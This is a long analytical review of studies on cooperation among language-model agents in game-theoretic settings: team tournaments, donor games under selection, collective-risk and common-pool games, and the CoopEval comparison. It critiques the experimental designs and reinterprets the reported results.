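Caution towards outsiders could also be useful. In *Reciprocity evolves more readily in competitive than cooperative socio-ecologies*, Romano, Saral and De Dreu simulated populations with different proportions of agents that gain most by exploiting a cooperator. Reciprocity evolved more readily when the risk of exploitation was high. Second movers in Papua New Guinea may have been protecting themselves when they returned less than an outsider had given, although the outsider could not exploit them further in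 a one-shot game.

The assumption that agents meet outsiders only once may matter more than either explanation. In *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024) questioned a similar assumption in Eric Schnell and Michael Muthukrishna's model of indirect reciprocity, where agents use reputation to decide whom to help. Agents in that model could first choose to cooperate with members of other groups, but were later paired only with members of their own group when deciding by reputation whether to help. In *Reply to Gross et al*, Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) defended this restriction, arguing that people interact more within their local groups. But they agreed that cooperation across the whole population would be more stable if people met outsiders more often than members of their own group.

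## Language models in rival teams

Efferson and colleagues' simulated agents became generous to their groupmates through many generations of selection. Language models have not undergone such selection, but they learn from text written by people, whose ancestors may have. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether repeated play and rivalry between teams also make language models cooperate more.

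### The tournament

Six players form two teams of three, and a single model plays all six. The researchers used three small open models, Qwen3, Phi4 and Cogito. In each round of a match, two players choose at the same time between "action_a", which is cooperation, and "action_b", which is defection. The neutral names make it less likely that a model reacts to the words "cooperate" and "defect" instead of the payoffs. According to the prompt, the player named on the left earns:

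| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 3 | 0 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 |

Either player may end a match after any round, and every match has a maximum length. Each player also has a total budget of rounds that is too small to play every match to the limit, so leaving a bad partner saves rounds for a better one. Every five rounds, the model drafts a long-term plan for its player based on all of that player's matches so far, then criticises and revises the draft. The model never changes during the tournament, so a player can learn only through its plan and the record of past games in its prompt.

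Tonini and Galke compared three conditions and ran each of them five times per model:

| Condition | Opponents | Matches | Goal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated interaction only | All five other players | 15 | Highest personal score |
| Group competition only | The three rivals | 9 | Highest group score |
| Both | All five other players | 15 | Highest group and personal score |

The prompt mentions teams only in the last two conditions. All three conditions allow repeated play within a match, so the "group competition only" condition removes games between teammates but not repeated play.

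### How often the models cooperated

The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative, over all rounds and in the first round of each match.

| Model | Rounds counted | Repeated interaction only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | All | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 | First | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Phi4 | All | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Phi4 | First | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
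| Cogito | All | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Cogito | First | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined condition. Players in that condition cooperated more with teammates than with rivals, and Tonini and Galke attribute most of the increase to games between teammates. The gap was largest for Phi4 and smallest for Cogito. Their paper plots this gap without giving the rates, but they can be roughly estimated. If all matches were equally long and each model treated rivals as it did under group competition alone, Phi4 cooperated with teammates about 88 per cent of the time and Qwen3 about 45 per cent.

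Tonini and Galke use the first round to measure one-shot cooperation, because the prompt hides the opponent's name and team until that round is over. But the players know that the match may continue, so a cooperative first move can be a way to encourage cooperation in later rounds. This makes it more like tit for tat's opening move than like cooperation with a stranger in a single encounter.

The first-round increases are also fairly uncertain. For Qwen3, the 95 per cent intervals are 0.20 to 0.34 with repeated interaction only and 0.31 to 0.47 with both, so they overlap. Their widths match those calculated by treating all 150 first moves in the five runs as independent. But moves in the same run come from six players who respond to one another, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

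Tonini and Galke tested only whether the combined condition produces more cooperation than either of the others, not whether its effect is super-additive. Testing for a super-additive effect requires a baseline with neither repetition nor teams, which the tournament lacks. Phi4's effect would be super-additive whatever the baseline, because its overall rate in the combined condition, 0.43, is more than the other two rates, 0.21 and 0.13, added together. Qwen3's effect would be super-additive only if its baseline rate were above 0.13, and Cogito's only if its baseline rate were above 0.54.

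### Why Cogito differs

After each match, the researchers asked each model about the rules, the state of the game and the opponent's behaviour. Cogito answered less accurately than the other two. Tonini and Galke suggest that it understood the game too poorly to play for its team, and that its cooperation came from built-in biases or superficial pattern matching. They also mention its training method, iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model uses extra computation to produce better answers and then learns to give such answers directly.

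Poor understanding could produce high cooperation, because a player that chose at random would cooperate half the time. Cogito's overall rates were between 0.50 and 0.59. Cooperation was also always named "action_a", so a preference for the option listed first would look like generosity. Swapping the two names in half the matches would test for that preference. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies and generations differ in how much they cooperate, so some of the difference may have little to do with teams.

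### Rivalry or instructions?

The repeated-interaction and combined conditions have the same 15 matches, payoffs and players, and differ only in the prompt. In the combined condition, the prompt also tells players which team they belong to and instructs them to raise that team's score. Phi4's increase from 0.21 to 0.43 could therefore come entirely from following that instruction, with no effect of rivalry.

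The payoffs make this explanation plausible. Two teammates earn 6 points for their team if both cooperate, 5 if one of them defects and 2 if both do. A player that tries only to maximize its team's score should therefore always cooperate with a teammate. Against a rival, defecting earns the team more in any single round. Players that followed this strategy would cooperate in 6 of the 15 matches in the combined condition, a rate of 0.40 if matches were equally long, and in none of the matches under group competition alone. Phi4's rates of 0.43 and 0.13 are close to this pattern. Qwen3's rates of 0.32 and 0.23 fit it less well, perhaps because the combined prompt also includes an instruction to get a high personal score, and because cooperating with a rival can earn more points over several rounds.

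The team goal can also explain the higher first-round cooperation rates. In the combined condition, two of a player's five opponents are teammates, and at first the player cannot tell which. If the opponent defects, cooperating earns the team 3 points more than defecting when the opponent is a teammate and 1 point less when the opponent is a rival, an average gain of 0.6. If the opponent cooperates, cooperating earns 1 point more with a teammate and 2 points less with a rival, an average loss of 0.8. A player who considered only the team's score in that round would therefore do better to cooperate if fewer than 43 per cent of first moves were cooperative. Phi4's rate was 43 per cent and Qwen3's was 39 per cent. Their closeness to this threshold may be a coincidence, but the higher rates need not reflect greater trust in strangers.

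Players' freedom to leave also affects the overall cooperation rate. The rate is calculated over rounds, so it rises if cooperative matches last longer, even if nobody becomes more willing to cooperate. If teammates always cooperated for ten rounds and rivals always defected for five, the rate would be 0.57, compared with 0.40 if all matches were the same length.

The tournament also lacks the selection that drives Efferson and colleagues' model. Nothing reproduces, losing teams suffer no consequence, and strategies that earn more do not spread, unlike in experiments that copy strategies by payoff. The teams are never pooled and regrouped. The result is good evidence that two small models cooperated more with teammates when the prompt gave them a team and a team goal, but it provides little evidence about whether group competition can make cooperation evolve.

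The study also gives two versions of the payoffs. In the paper's table, an exploited cooperator gets −1 and two defectors get 0 each, while in the prompt these payoffs are 0 and 1. The project page, also called *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), presents the table's version as the one used. However, a sample match record in the prompt gives an exploited cooperator 0, so the models probably played with the prompt's payoffs. Cooperation is easier to sustain with the table's payoffs, because cooperating with a partner who never forgives a defection is the better choice if the chance of another round is above 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the prompt's payoffs. The comparison between conditions should still hold if all three used the same numbers, but anyone repeating the tournament would need to know which payoffs were used.

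### The missing control

A better test would vary the goal and the teams separately, with the same 15 matches each time:

| Goal in the prompt | No teams mentioned | Teams and standings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | Already run | Missing |
| Own score and the combined score of three named players | Missing | Already run, with the three players described as a team |

In the most informative missing case, players would see their teams and the standings but be told to maximise only their own score. If Phi4 still cooperated about 43 per cent of the time, rivalry would be enough to explain the increase. If its cooperation rate fell back to about 21 per cent, the instruction would be the better explanation. The other missing case would test whether a shared goal increases cooperation without any rival.

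Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen used a similar design with people in *Unity Through Rivalry*. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma either on their own or in a tournament against another pair. Winning the tournament earned no money, so the material incentives were the same in both cases. Competition still increased cooperation within pairs, and the effect grew as the players gained experience. This result makes the same test worth running on language models.

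### Later studies of goals and groups

Nobody appears to have repeated the tournament with stronger models, but several newer studies vary the goal or the groups separately. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), which Galke also worked on, tested five small models with no rival teams. The prompt told each model to maximise its own energy in one condition and the total energy of all five in the other. The models earned energy by solving problems and used it whenever they generated text. A model that ran out became inactive until another donated energy to it.

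With the selfish goal, no model ever donated. With the shared goal, the most generous model used 29 per cent of its actions to donate, and three others used between 3 and 13 per cent. The most generous model never ran out of energy under the selfish goal, but ran out in two of five runs under the shared one. Changing the goal was therefore enough to make some models help others at a loss to themselves. But when the researchers deducted the same amount of energy from large and small models for the same amount of text, no model ran out of energy and none donated under either goal, so the effect of the goal depended on whether any model needed rescuing.

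Instructions and incentives do not always get agents to help each other, either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) study agents that fail to collaborate even when they would lose nothing by helping. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents succeed or fail as one team but can see which model family each member belongs to. As the title indicates, this information makes them cooperate less well.

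Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, simulated 20 agents divided into two groups with meaningless names and no team score. Over 500 turns, the agents complimented, criticised or cooperated with partners chosen at random, and each act raised or lowered trust on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents trusted both groups equally when the prompts hid the group names, but all six small models came to favour their own group, by between 0.014 and 0.100, when the names were visible. Limiting how often agents could cooperate did not increase this bias, and for some models the bias fell considerably. However, the limit applied to individual agents, so it did not make the groups compete with each other.

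Agents in Lee's unlimited condition gave up nothing by cooperating, and this may matter a great deal. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, some much stronger than those in the tournament. Agents in two arbitrary groups spent ten rounds dividing points between a groupmate and an outsider. Chen then measured favouritism as the points an agent gave a groupmate minus those it gave an outsider, out of ten. A group name alone often produced a difference of 6 to 9 points when the agent could keep nothing for itself. When it could keep points, the typical difference was only about 2. The ten rounds of history then added between 3.5 and 8 points for eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models.

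To find out what the agents had learned from their history, Chen replaced it with scripted versions:

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone divides points equally | Own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most models did what they had seen their group do, even when that meant favouring outsiders. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but largely declined to favour its own group. GPT-6 Astra almost always divided points equally when the history was real. Chen attributes this to the model's opening moves. Every agent began with an equal division, so none saw favouritism to copy. Strong models in a tournament with visible teams and a personal goal might therefore treat teammates and rivals alike unless a player began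 to discriminate.

Chen's work also bears on Tonini and Galke's own explanation, that an external enemy pressures a team to cooperate. In one scripted history, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. This had no general effect on favouritism across the fifteen OpenAI models. GPT-4o's favouritism towards its own group rose by 2.4 points, while GPT-5.1's fell by 2.0. GPT-6 Astra reported a much stronger attachment to its group and treated familiar groupmates better, but still gave nothing extra to groupmates it had never met.

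A language model encounters even this kind of enemy as text. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) created the threat by inserting statements into the memories of 25 agents in a virtual town, for example that the other group endangered their safety and resources. Such experiments can show how models respond to a description of rivalry. An experiment testing whether rivalry itself changes behaviour would also have to make a team's defeat affect what happens to its members.

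## Language models under selection in small and large groups

The tournament between teams of language models had no selection. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had already reported an experiment in which low scorers dropped out and survivors passed on their strategies. All the agents belonged to one population, so the experiment tested selection without isolation or pooling.

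### A society of twelve agents

Twelve copies of a model play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair may give any part of what it has to the other, who receives twice as much. The roles then alternate. No two agents meet more than once, so a recipient can never return the favor to its donor. But each donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away the last time it was a donor, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. Agents can therefore give more to those with a reputation for generosity.

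The six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own versions, and the twelve play again. Vallinder and Hughes continued this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models that are now old:

| Model | Average resources over ten generations | Change in average gift per generation, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose strongly in three of five runs | +4.35% |
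| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable trend, and several runs rose and then crashed | +1.23% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | −1.65% |

Claude's three successful runs began with average gifts of 50 to 54 per cent of an agent's resources, and its two unsuccessful runs began with 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society below some threshold of initial generosity will inevitably end in defection. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, and chance can strongly affect such a small population. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), copies of GPT-4o had to agree on a name for an object. The winning name varied from run to run with eight agents, but with 800 a slight bias towards one name consistently decided the result.

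Agents in the donor game compete for survival with the same agents they give to, so every gift helps a rival. Generosity improves an agent's chances only if other donors reward it enough. In six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's best run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents that dropped out. Vallinder and Hughes consider this effect quite weak.

When donors could also spend resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's, Claude's societies did even better, but Gemini's did much worse. Gemini agents punished the recipient in 14 per cent of encounters, and Claude agents did so in fewer than 0.1 per cent.

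### Selection or biased rewriting?

Donations could rise even if generosity had no effect on survival. New agents do not copy the survivors' strategies exactly, and Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's new strategies were often more generous than the originals, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. A small bias of this kind would accumulate over ten generations and look like selection.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents can change when only their prompts are rewritten. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each task), solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt,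 the model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

A third, neutral condition had no payments. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
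|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the neutral condition, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, about half as much as in the market that rewarded accuracy. This rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it was large enough to affect the interpretation of the results. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines than in the neutral condition, so selection had some effect there. Agents in that market also used more tokens, but rewriting alone could have caused this. The neutral condition probably overstates the role of rewriting in the market with fines, because it replaced more than twice as many agents as that market did.

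A neutral version of the donor game would pick six survivors at random and leave the prompts unchanged. If Claude's donations still rose as quickly, the way it rewrites strategies would be enough to explain the rise. The arithmetic experiment cannot show what would happen in the donor game, because a model may tend strongly to write careful instructions without tending to write generous ones.

The same problem arises wherever a model produces the variation that selection acts on. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) also removes selection, to study how a model's own biases steer computer programs that it rewrites repeatedly. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) lets language models propose and vote on norms for using a common resource, and notes that the resulting norms depend partly on the models' built-in biases.

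### Newer models in repeated pairs

Two 2026 studies tested newer models under selection, but they extend a different experiment, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), by Richard Willis and others. In that experiment, a model writes aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a model translates each strategy into code. Twelve agents then play matches of 1,000 rounds, and higher-scoring attitudes spread until one has taken over. Partners can reward and punish each other directly, which they can't do in the donor game.

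Under this protocol, an attitude that starts with four of the twelve agents should take over in one third of runs if payoffs make no difference. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash with three kinds of prompt each. The aggressive attitude took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found a range of 1 to 23 per cent for four Chinese models. Selection therefore worked against aggression in all 24 combinations of model and prompt.

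This advantage depended on moves being carried out as intended. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, the aggressive attitude took over in 14 to 44 per cent of runs, and in more than a third of runs for 10 of the 24 combinations.

Comparisons between companies are less certain. In the first study, each company's model translated its own strategies into code, so a difference in outcomes could partly reflect coding ability. *Not a Monolith* used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate the strategies of all four Chinese models, and their outcomes still differed. With the default prompt, aggression took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

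### When groupmates are the only rivals

In a single-group population, an agent can outperform the others by doing something that hurts everyone, as long as it hurts the others more. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions total less than 120 units, a catastrophe destroys all the players' remaining units with probability p.

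Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Suppose it plays this way with five agents that contribute 2 units every round, and p is 0.9. The group contributes 118 units and misses the target. Qwen can then expect to keep 2.2 units, and each of the others 2.0. If Qwen had contributed 2 units in the last round, all six would have kept 20. Withholding that contribution lowers Qwen's own expected payoff by 17.8 units but leaves it with more than any other member of the group.

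Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from mixed groups of five models to calculate which model would prevail if agents copied higher earners. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At p = 0.9, the groups would reach the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if the model were chosen at random. In a population of 30, with groups of six formed at random, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. The favoured model changed in populations as small as seven or eight agents.

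Groups had six members in both cases, so the difference came from population size. In a larger population, an agent that ruins its own group falls behind agents in groups that succeed. Murase and colleagues' pairs had a similar problem, because an agent's partner was also the agent most likely to copy it. The larger population did not help at low risk, where selection favoured Qwen in both cases. The results also changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the models, so they do not show that larger populations generally favour fair contributors.

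### Hundreds of agents in groups of 4 or 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, kept the population at 512 and varied group size. They used three inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 strategies with a Collective attitude and 512 with a Selfish one, then translated them into code, for a total of 9,216 strategies. The Collective prompts asked for an altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial strategy, and the Selfish prompts used words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested".

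Each game lasts 20 rounds. Agents see how many others cooperated in the previous round but not which ones.

- In the public goods game, each agent keeps one unit or contributes it, and contributions double.
- In the collective-risk game, contributing costs one unit. If at least half the group contributes in a round, every member receives two units.
- In the common-pool game, members harvest a stock that grows back. A defector takes twice as much as a cooperator, and the stock collapses if too many defect.

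The simulation represents 512 people who each use an AI assistant with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, they play in random groups of 4 or 64 until each has played four games. Each user then compares earnings with another user chosen at random, and is more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user earned more. Mutation occasionally changes a user's model or attitude. Users who change receive a new strategy from the original sets, so no model rewrites strategies during the simulation and biased rewriting cannot accumulate.

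Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size. The table gives averages for the last 100 generations, and the results of repeating the study with 16 games per generation. Welfare is 0 per cent when a group earns the lowest total payoff possible and 100 per cent when it earns the highest.

| Game | Group size | Collective share, 4 games | Welfare, 4 games | Collective share, 16 games | Welfare, 16 games |
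|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | 40% | 63% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | 19% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | 54% | 90% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | 20% | 14% |

Small groups did much better in every game. In the collective-risk game, large groups scored 23 per cent, slightly below the 24 per cent that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. The payoff is lowest when 31 members contribute, one short of the 32 needed, rather than when nobody does.

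Some of this difference exists before selection begins. In the common-pool game, groups of 64 with only Gemini's Collective strategies reached about 50 per cent of the possible welfare, although Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four with any mixture of attitudes. The models also differed in popularity. Gemini accounted for 84 per cent of users in small common-pool groups, and GPT's Selfish strategies accounted for 80 per cent in large collective-risk groups.

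### Does group selection explain the difference?

Willis and colleagues attribute the larger Collective shares in small public goods and common-pool groups to group selection. If half of all users are Collective, about one in 16 random groups of four is entirely Collective, but a random group of 64 practically never is. If the all-Collective groups earn much more than the others, their members are more likely to be copied, even if Collective users do worse in mixed groups.

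The groups in this simulation form at random for every game, which gives unconditional cooperators no advantage, as Cooper and Wallace found for groups that last one generation. The groups also never split or replace one another, and users can copy anyone in the population.

Willis and colleagues reason that with few games per generation, some users happen to meet mostly cooperative companions, and group selection can act on these differences. With 16 games, good and bad luck should largely cancel out. Yet in every game, varying the number played per generation changed the Collective share by no more than two percentage points.

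The copying rule helps explain why, because payoffs range from 0 to 1 and even the largest possible difference raises the chance of copying only from 50 to 73 per cent. Over this range the chance rises almost in a straight line with the difference in payoffs, so lucky and unlucky results nearly cancel out even with four games, and an attitude's average payoff determines whether it spreads. The test therefore counts against an explanation based on lucky groups, but not against one in which small groups change average payoffs.

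If payoffs made no difference, the Collective share would fluctuate by chance but average 50 per cent in the long run, because mutation is equally likely in both directions. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) gives a similar result for a different way of revising strategies, in which mutation alone determines the long-run behaviour of players who ignore payoffs. A Collective share of 40 per cent in the public goods game therefore means that selection worked against the Collective attitude, though much less than in large groups. If attitude were the only inherited difference, a Selfish payoff advantage of about half a per cent of the possible payoff range would be enough to produce this share.

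Making users respond more strongly to payoffs, by raising the copying rule's selection strength β, reinforces this reading. These are the results for groups of four:

| Selection strength β | Public goods, Collective share | Public goods, welfare | Common pool, Collective share | Common pool, welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 71% | 61% | 83% |
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 56% | 91% |
| 4 | 18% | 49% | 12% | 94% |

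In the public goods game, the share of Collective users shrank as selection became stronger, which suggests that selection did not favour them. In the common-pool game, they had a modest advantage at the two lower selection strengths and lost it at the highest. Welfare still rose to 94 per cent because Gemini's Selfish strategies, which use the stock well in small groups, took over 87 per cent of the population. The share of Collective users is therefore a poor measure of how much a population cooperates.

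### Strategies that depend on the group

In the public goods game, welfare equals the share of moves that are contributions, because each contribution adds one unit to the group's total. In groups of four, 65 per cent of moves were contributions although only 40 per cent of users were Collective. Even if Collective users always contributed, Selfish users would have had to contribute at least 40 per cent of the time. In groups of 64, only 4 per cent of moves were contributions although 11 per cent of users were Collective, so Collective users must have kept their unit most of the time.

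Strategies of both attitudes evidently responded to how the other players behaved. When the researchers tested the public goods strategies against every possible history of a seven-round game with three others, the Selfish strategies contributed only 8 to 14 per cent of the time on average. They contributed far more in the evolved groups of four, where others were contributing too.

A strategy typical of Gemini's Collective set shows how conditional play can make group size matter. In a group of four, it contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least two of the three others contributed in the previous round. The table compares this strategy over 20 rounds with an agent that never contributes, leaving out the strategy's random attempts to restart cooperation.

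| Number of the three others that use the strategy | Payoff to an agent using it | Payoff to a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 |

When exactly two of a player's companions use the strategy, the group keeps cooperating if the player also contributes, but the others stop after one round if the player defects. Defecting earns more in the other three cases, but usually by only half a unit. If half the population uses the strategy, its users earn 26.2 on average and defectors earn 24.3. The strategy would spread whenever its share was between about 15 and 72 per cent, even though all groups form at random.

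In a group of 64, the same code requires 32 other contributors. An agent using it then always earns less than a defector would in its place. Even when its contribution is needed to keep the others contributing, it earns 20.6 and a defector would earn 21, because with 33 contributors among 64 members, each contributor gets back barely more than the unit it gave up.

Group size has the same effect on Herold's proposers and responders, since a single rewarder could change the behaviour of a small group but seldom that of a larger one. This could still count as group selection under D. S. Wilson's broad definition, because groups with enough contributors earn more than others. But the benefit comes from changing what one's companions do, so it does not require Collective users to meet one another more often than they would by chance.

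The example uses one strategy against constant defectors, whereas the simulation drew on hundreds of strategies for each model and attitude, many of them easier to exploit than the one in the example. Collective strategies from Claude and GPT typically kept contributing when only about one of the three others did, which lets defectors benefit for longer. That may be why selection still worked against the Collective attitude overall.

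### What a contribution returns to its giver

Members of small groups also get more of their own contribution back. For each unit contributed to the public good, the giver gets back 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. The giver therefore loses, on balance, 0.5 per unit in the small group and 0.97 in the large one.

This alone cannot explain the public goods result. If Collective users always contributed and Selfish users never did, Selfish users would score 0.25 higher in groups of four and 0.33 higher in groups of 64, on the study's payoff scale from 0 (the worst total an agent could earn) to 1 (the best). Under the study's copying rule and mutation rate, the Collective share would then fall to about 2 per cent at both group sizes. Willis and colleagues found a share of 40 per cent, so conditional play must account for most of the difference.

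In the collective-risk game, a one-unit contribution returns two units to the contributor if it is the one that brings the number of contributors up to half the group, and nothing otherwise. If agents choose independently, this happens at most 44 per cent of the time in a group of four and about 10 per cent in a group of 64, so the expected return is at most 0.89 units in the small group and 0.20 in the large one. An unconditional contributor loses in both cases, but much less in the small group. The Collective strategies also tended to contribute when enough others were already doing so, which gave Selfish strategies an easy advantage and helps explain why the Collective share was low even in groups of four.

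In the common-pool game, the benefit an agent gets from its own restraint may be enough to explain the result. The table shows harvest totals under the game's growth rule for groups of four in which each agent either always holds back or always takes the larger harvest. The totals cover 20 rounds, and one unit is a restrained harvest from a full stock.

| Number of the three others that hold back | Total if the agent holds back | Total if it takes the larger harvest |
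|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

An agent with one greedy companion earns almost twice as much by holding back, because a second greedy member would soon exhaust the stock. Agents that always hold back would increase to about 84 per cent of the population, even without memory or favourable grouping. In a group of 64, one agent has so little effect on the stock that it earns almost twice as much by taking the larger harvest. Among 63 restrained companions, it would earn 39.4 that way and 20 by holding back.

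In many groups of four, holding back is therefore in an agent's own interest, which also explains how strategies labelled Selfish could manage the stock so well.

Changing the games could distinguish between the two alternatives. In the public goods game, multiplying contributions by 32 instead of 2 in groups of 64 would return half of each contribution to its giver, as in groups of four. The larger multiplier would also make cooperation far more valuable to everyone else, but with random groups this should not help unconditional contributors relative to defectors. A second test would be to replace the strategies with versions that contribute equally often but ignore what others do. If the difference between small and large groups remained, conditional play could not be its cause.

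A direct test of group selection would keep groups together for several generations of copying, or let successful groups replace unsuccessful ones. Luis Celiktemel and colleagues appear to have run such a test in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026). According to Huynh and colleagues, prompts in that study collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

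## Language models whose partners change

When groups of animals or people mix, individuals get new partners but keep their memories. What a language model remembers of earlier games is usually just text in its prompt. An experimenter can therefore clear an agent's memory and leave it with the same partner, change the partner and leave the memory, or do both. For agents that respond to what others have done, these resets have different effects:

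| | Memory kept | Memory cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner | Trust and grudges both continue | Both agents start afresh, and a defector can exploit the same partner again |
| New partner | The agent knows how others have behaved, but knows nothing about this partner unless it can see the partner's record | Nothing remains of earlier play |

### Strangers with visible records

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supporting cooperation, using six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points.

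The models played a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, a public goods game in which three players' contributions were multiplied by 1.5, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2, so a player gains by naming a number slightly below the other's. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

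Tewolde and colleagues ran each game without any support and with these additions:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- Reputation: further rounds are just as likely, but each is with new partners, whose last three rounds are visible. A richer version also shows how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
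- Mediation: players can let a mediator choose their move.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games come from rescaling the paper's average payoffs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
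|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, richer records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Changing partners every round cut the average score from 0.587 to 0.321, even though agents could see their new partners' records. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the score is the share of cooperative moves, cooperation fell from 77 to 41 per cent.

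The trust game makes reputation look more effective than it was. In that game, the two players' total payoff is 20 if the first player invests and 8 otherwise, regardless of what the second player does. A score of 0.67 therefore shows that first players often invested, but does not show whether second players shared the returns. Without the trust game, the average score is 0.49 with repetition and 0.21 with reputation.

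Agents in this experiment always saw their new partners' records when they changed partners, so the experiment does not show the effect of changing partners alone. The closest case is the game without support, where the score was 0.072, but that game also had no later rounds in which a defector could face consequences for defecting.

### Why the records helped so little

In theory, reputation can support full cooperation just as repetition can. Tewolde and colleagues prove this with a rule that gives every agent good standing at first. An agent loses its good standing only if it defects when everyone else in its game has good standing. Other agents then defect against it. To apply the rule, an agent has to know whom its partner defected against, because defecting against an agent that has lost its good standing is legitimate punishment. The richer records contain this information, but the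 models cooperated less when given those records.

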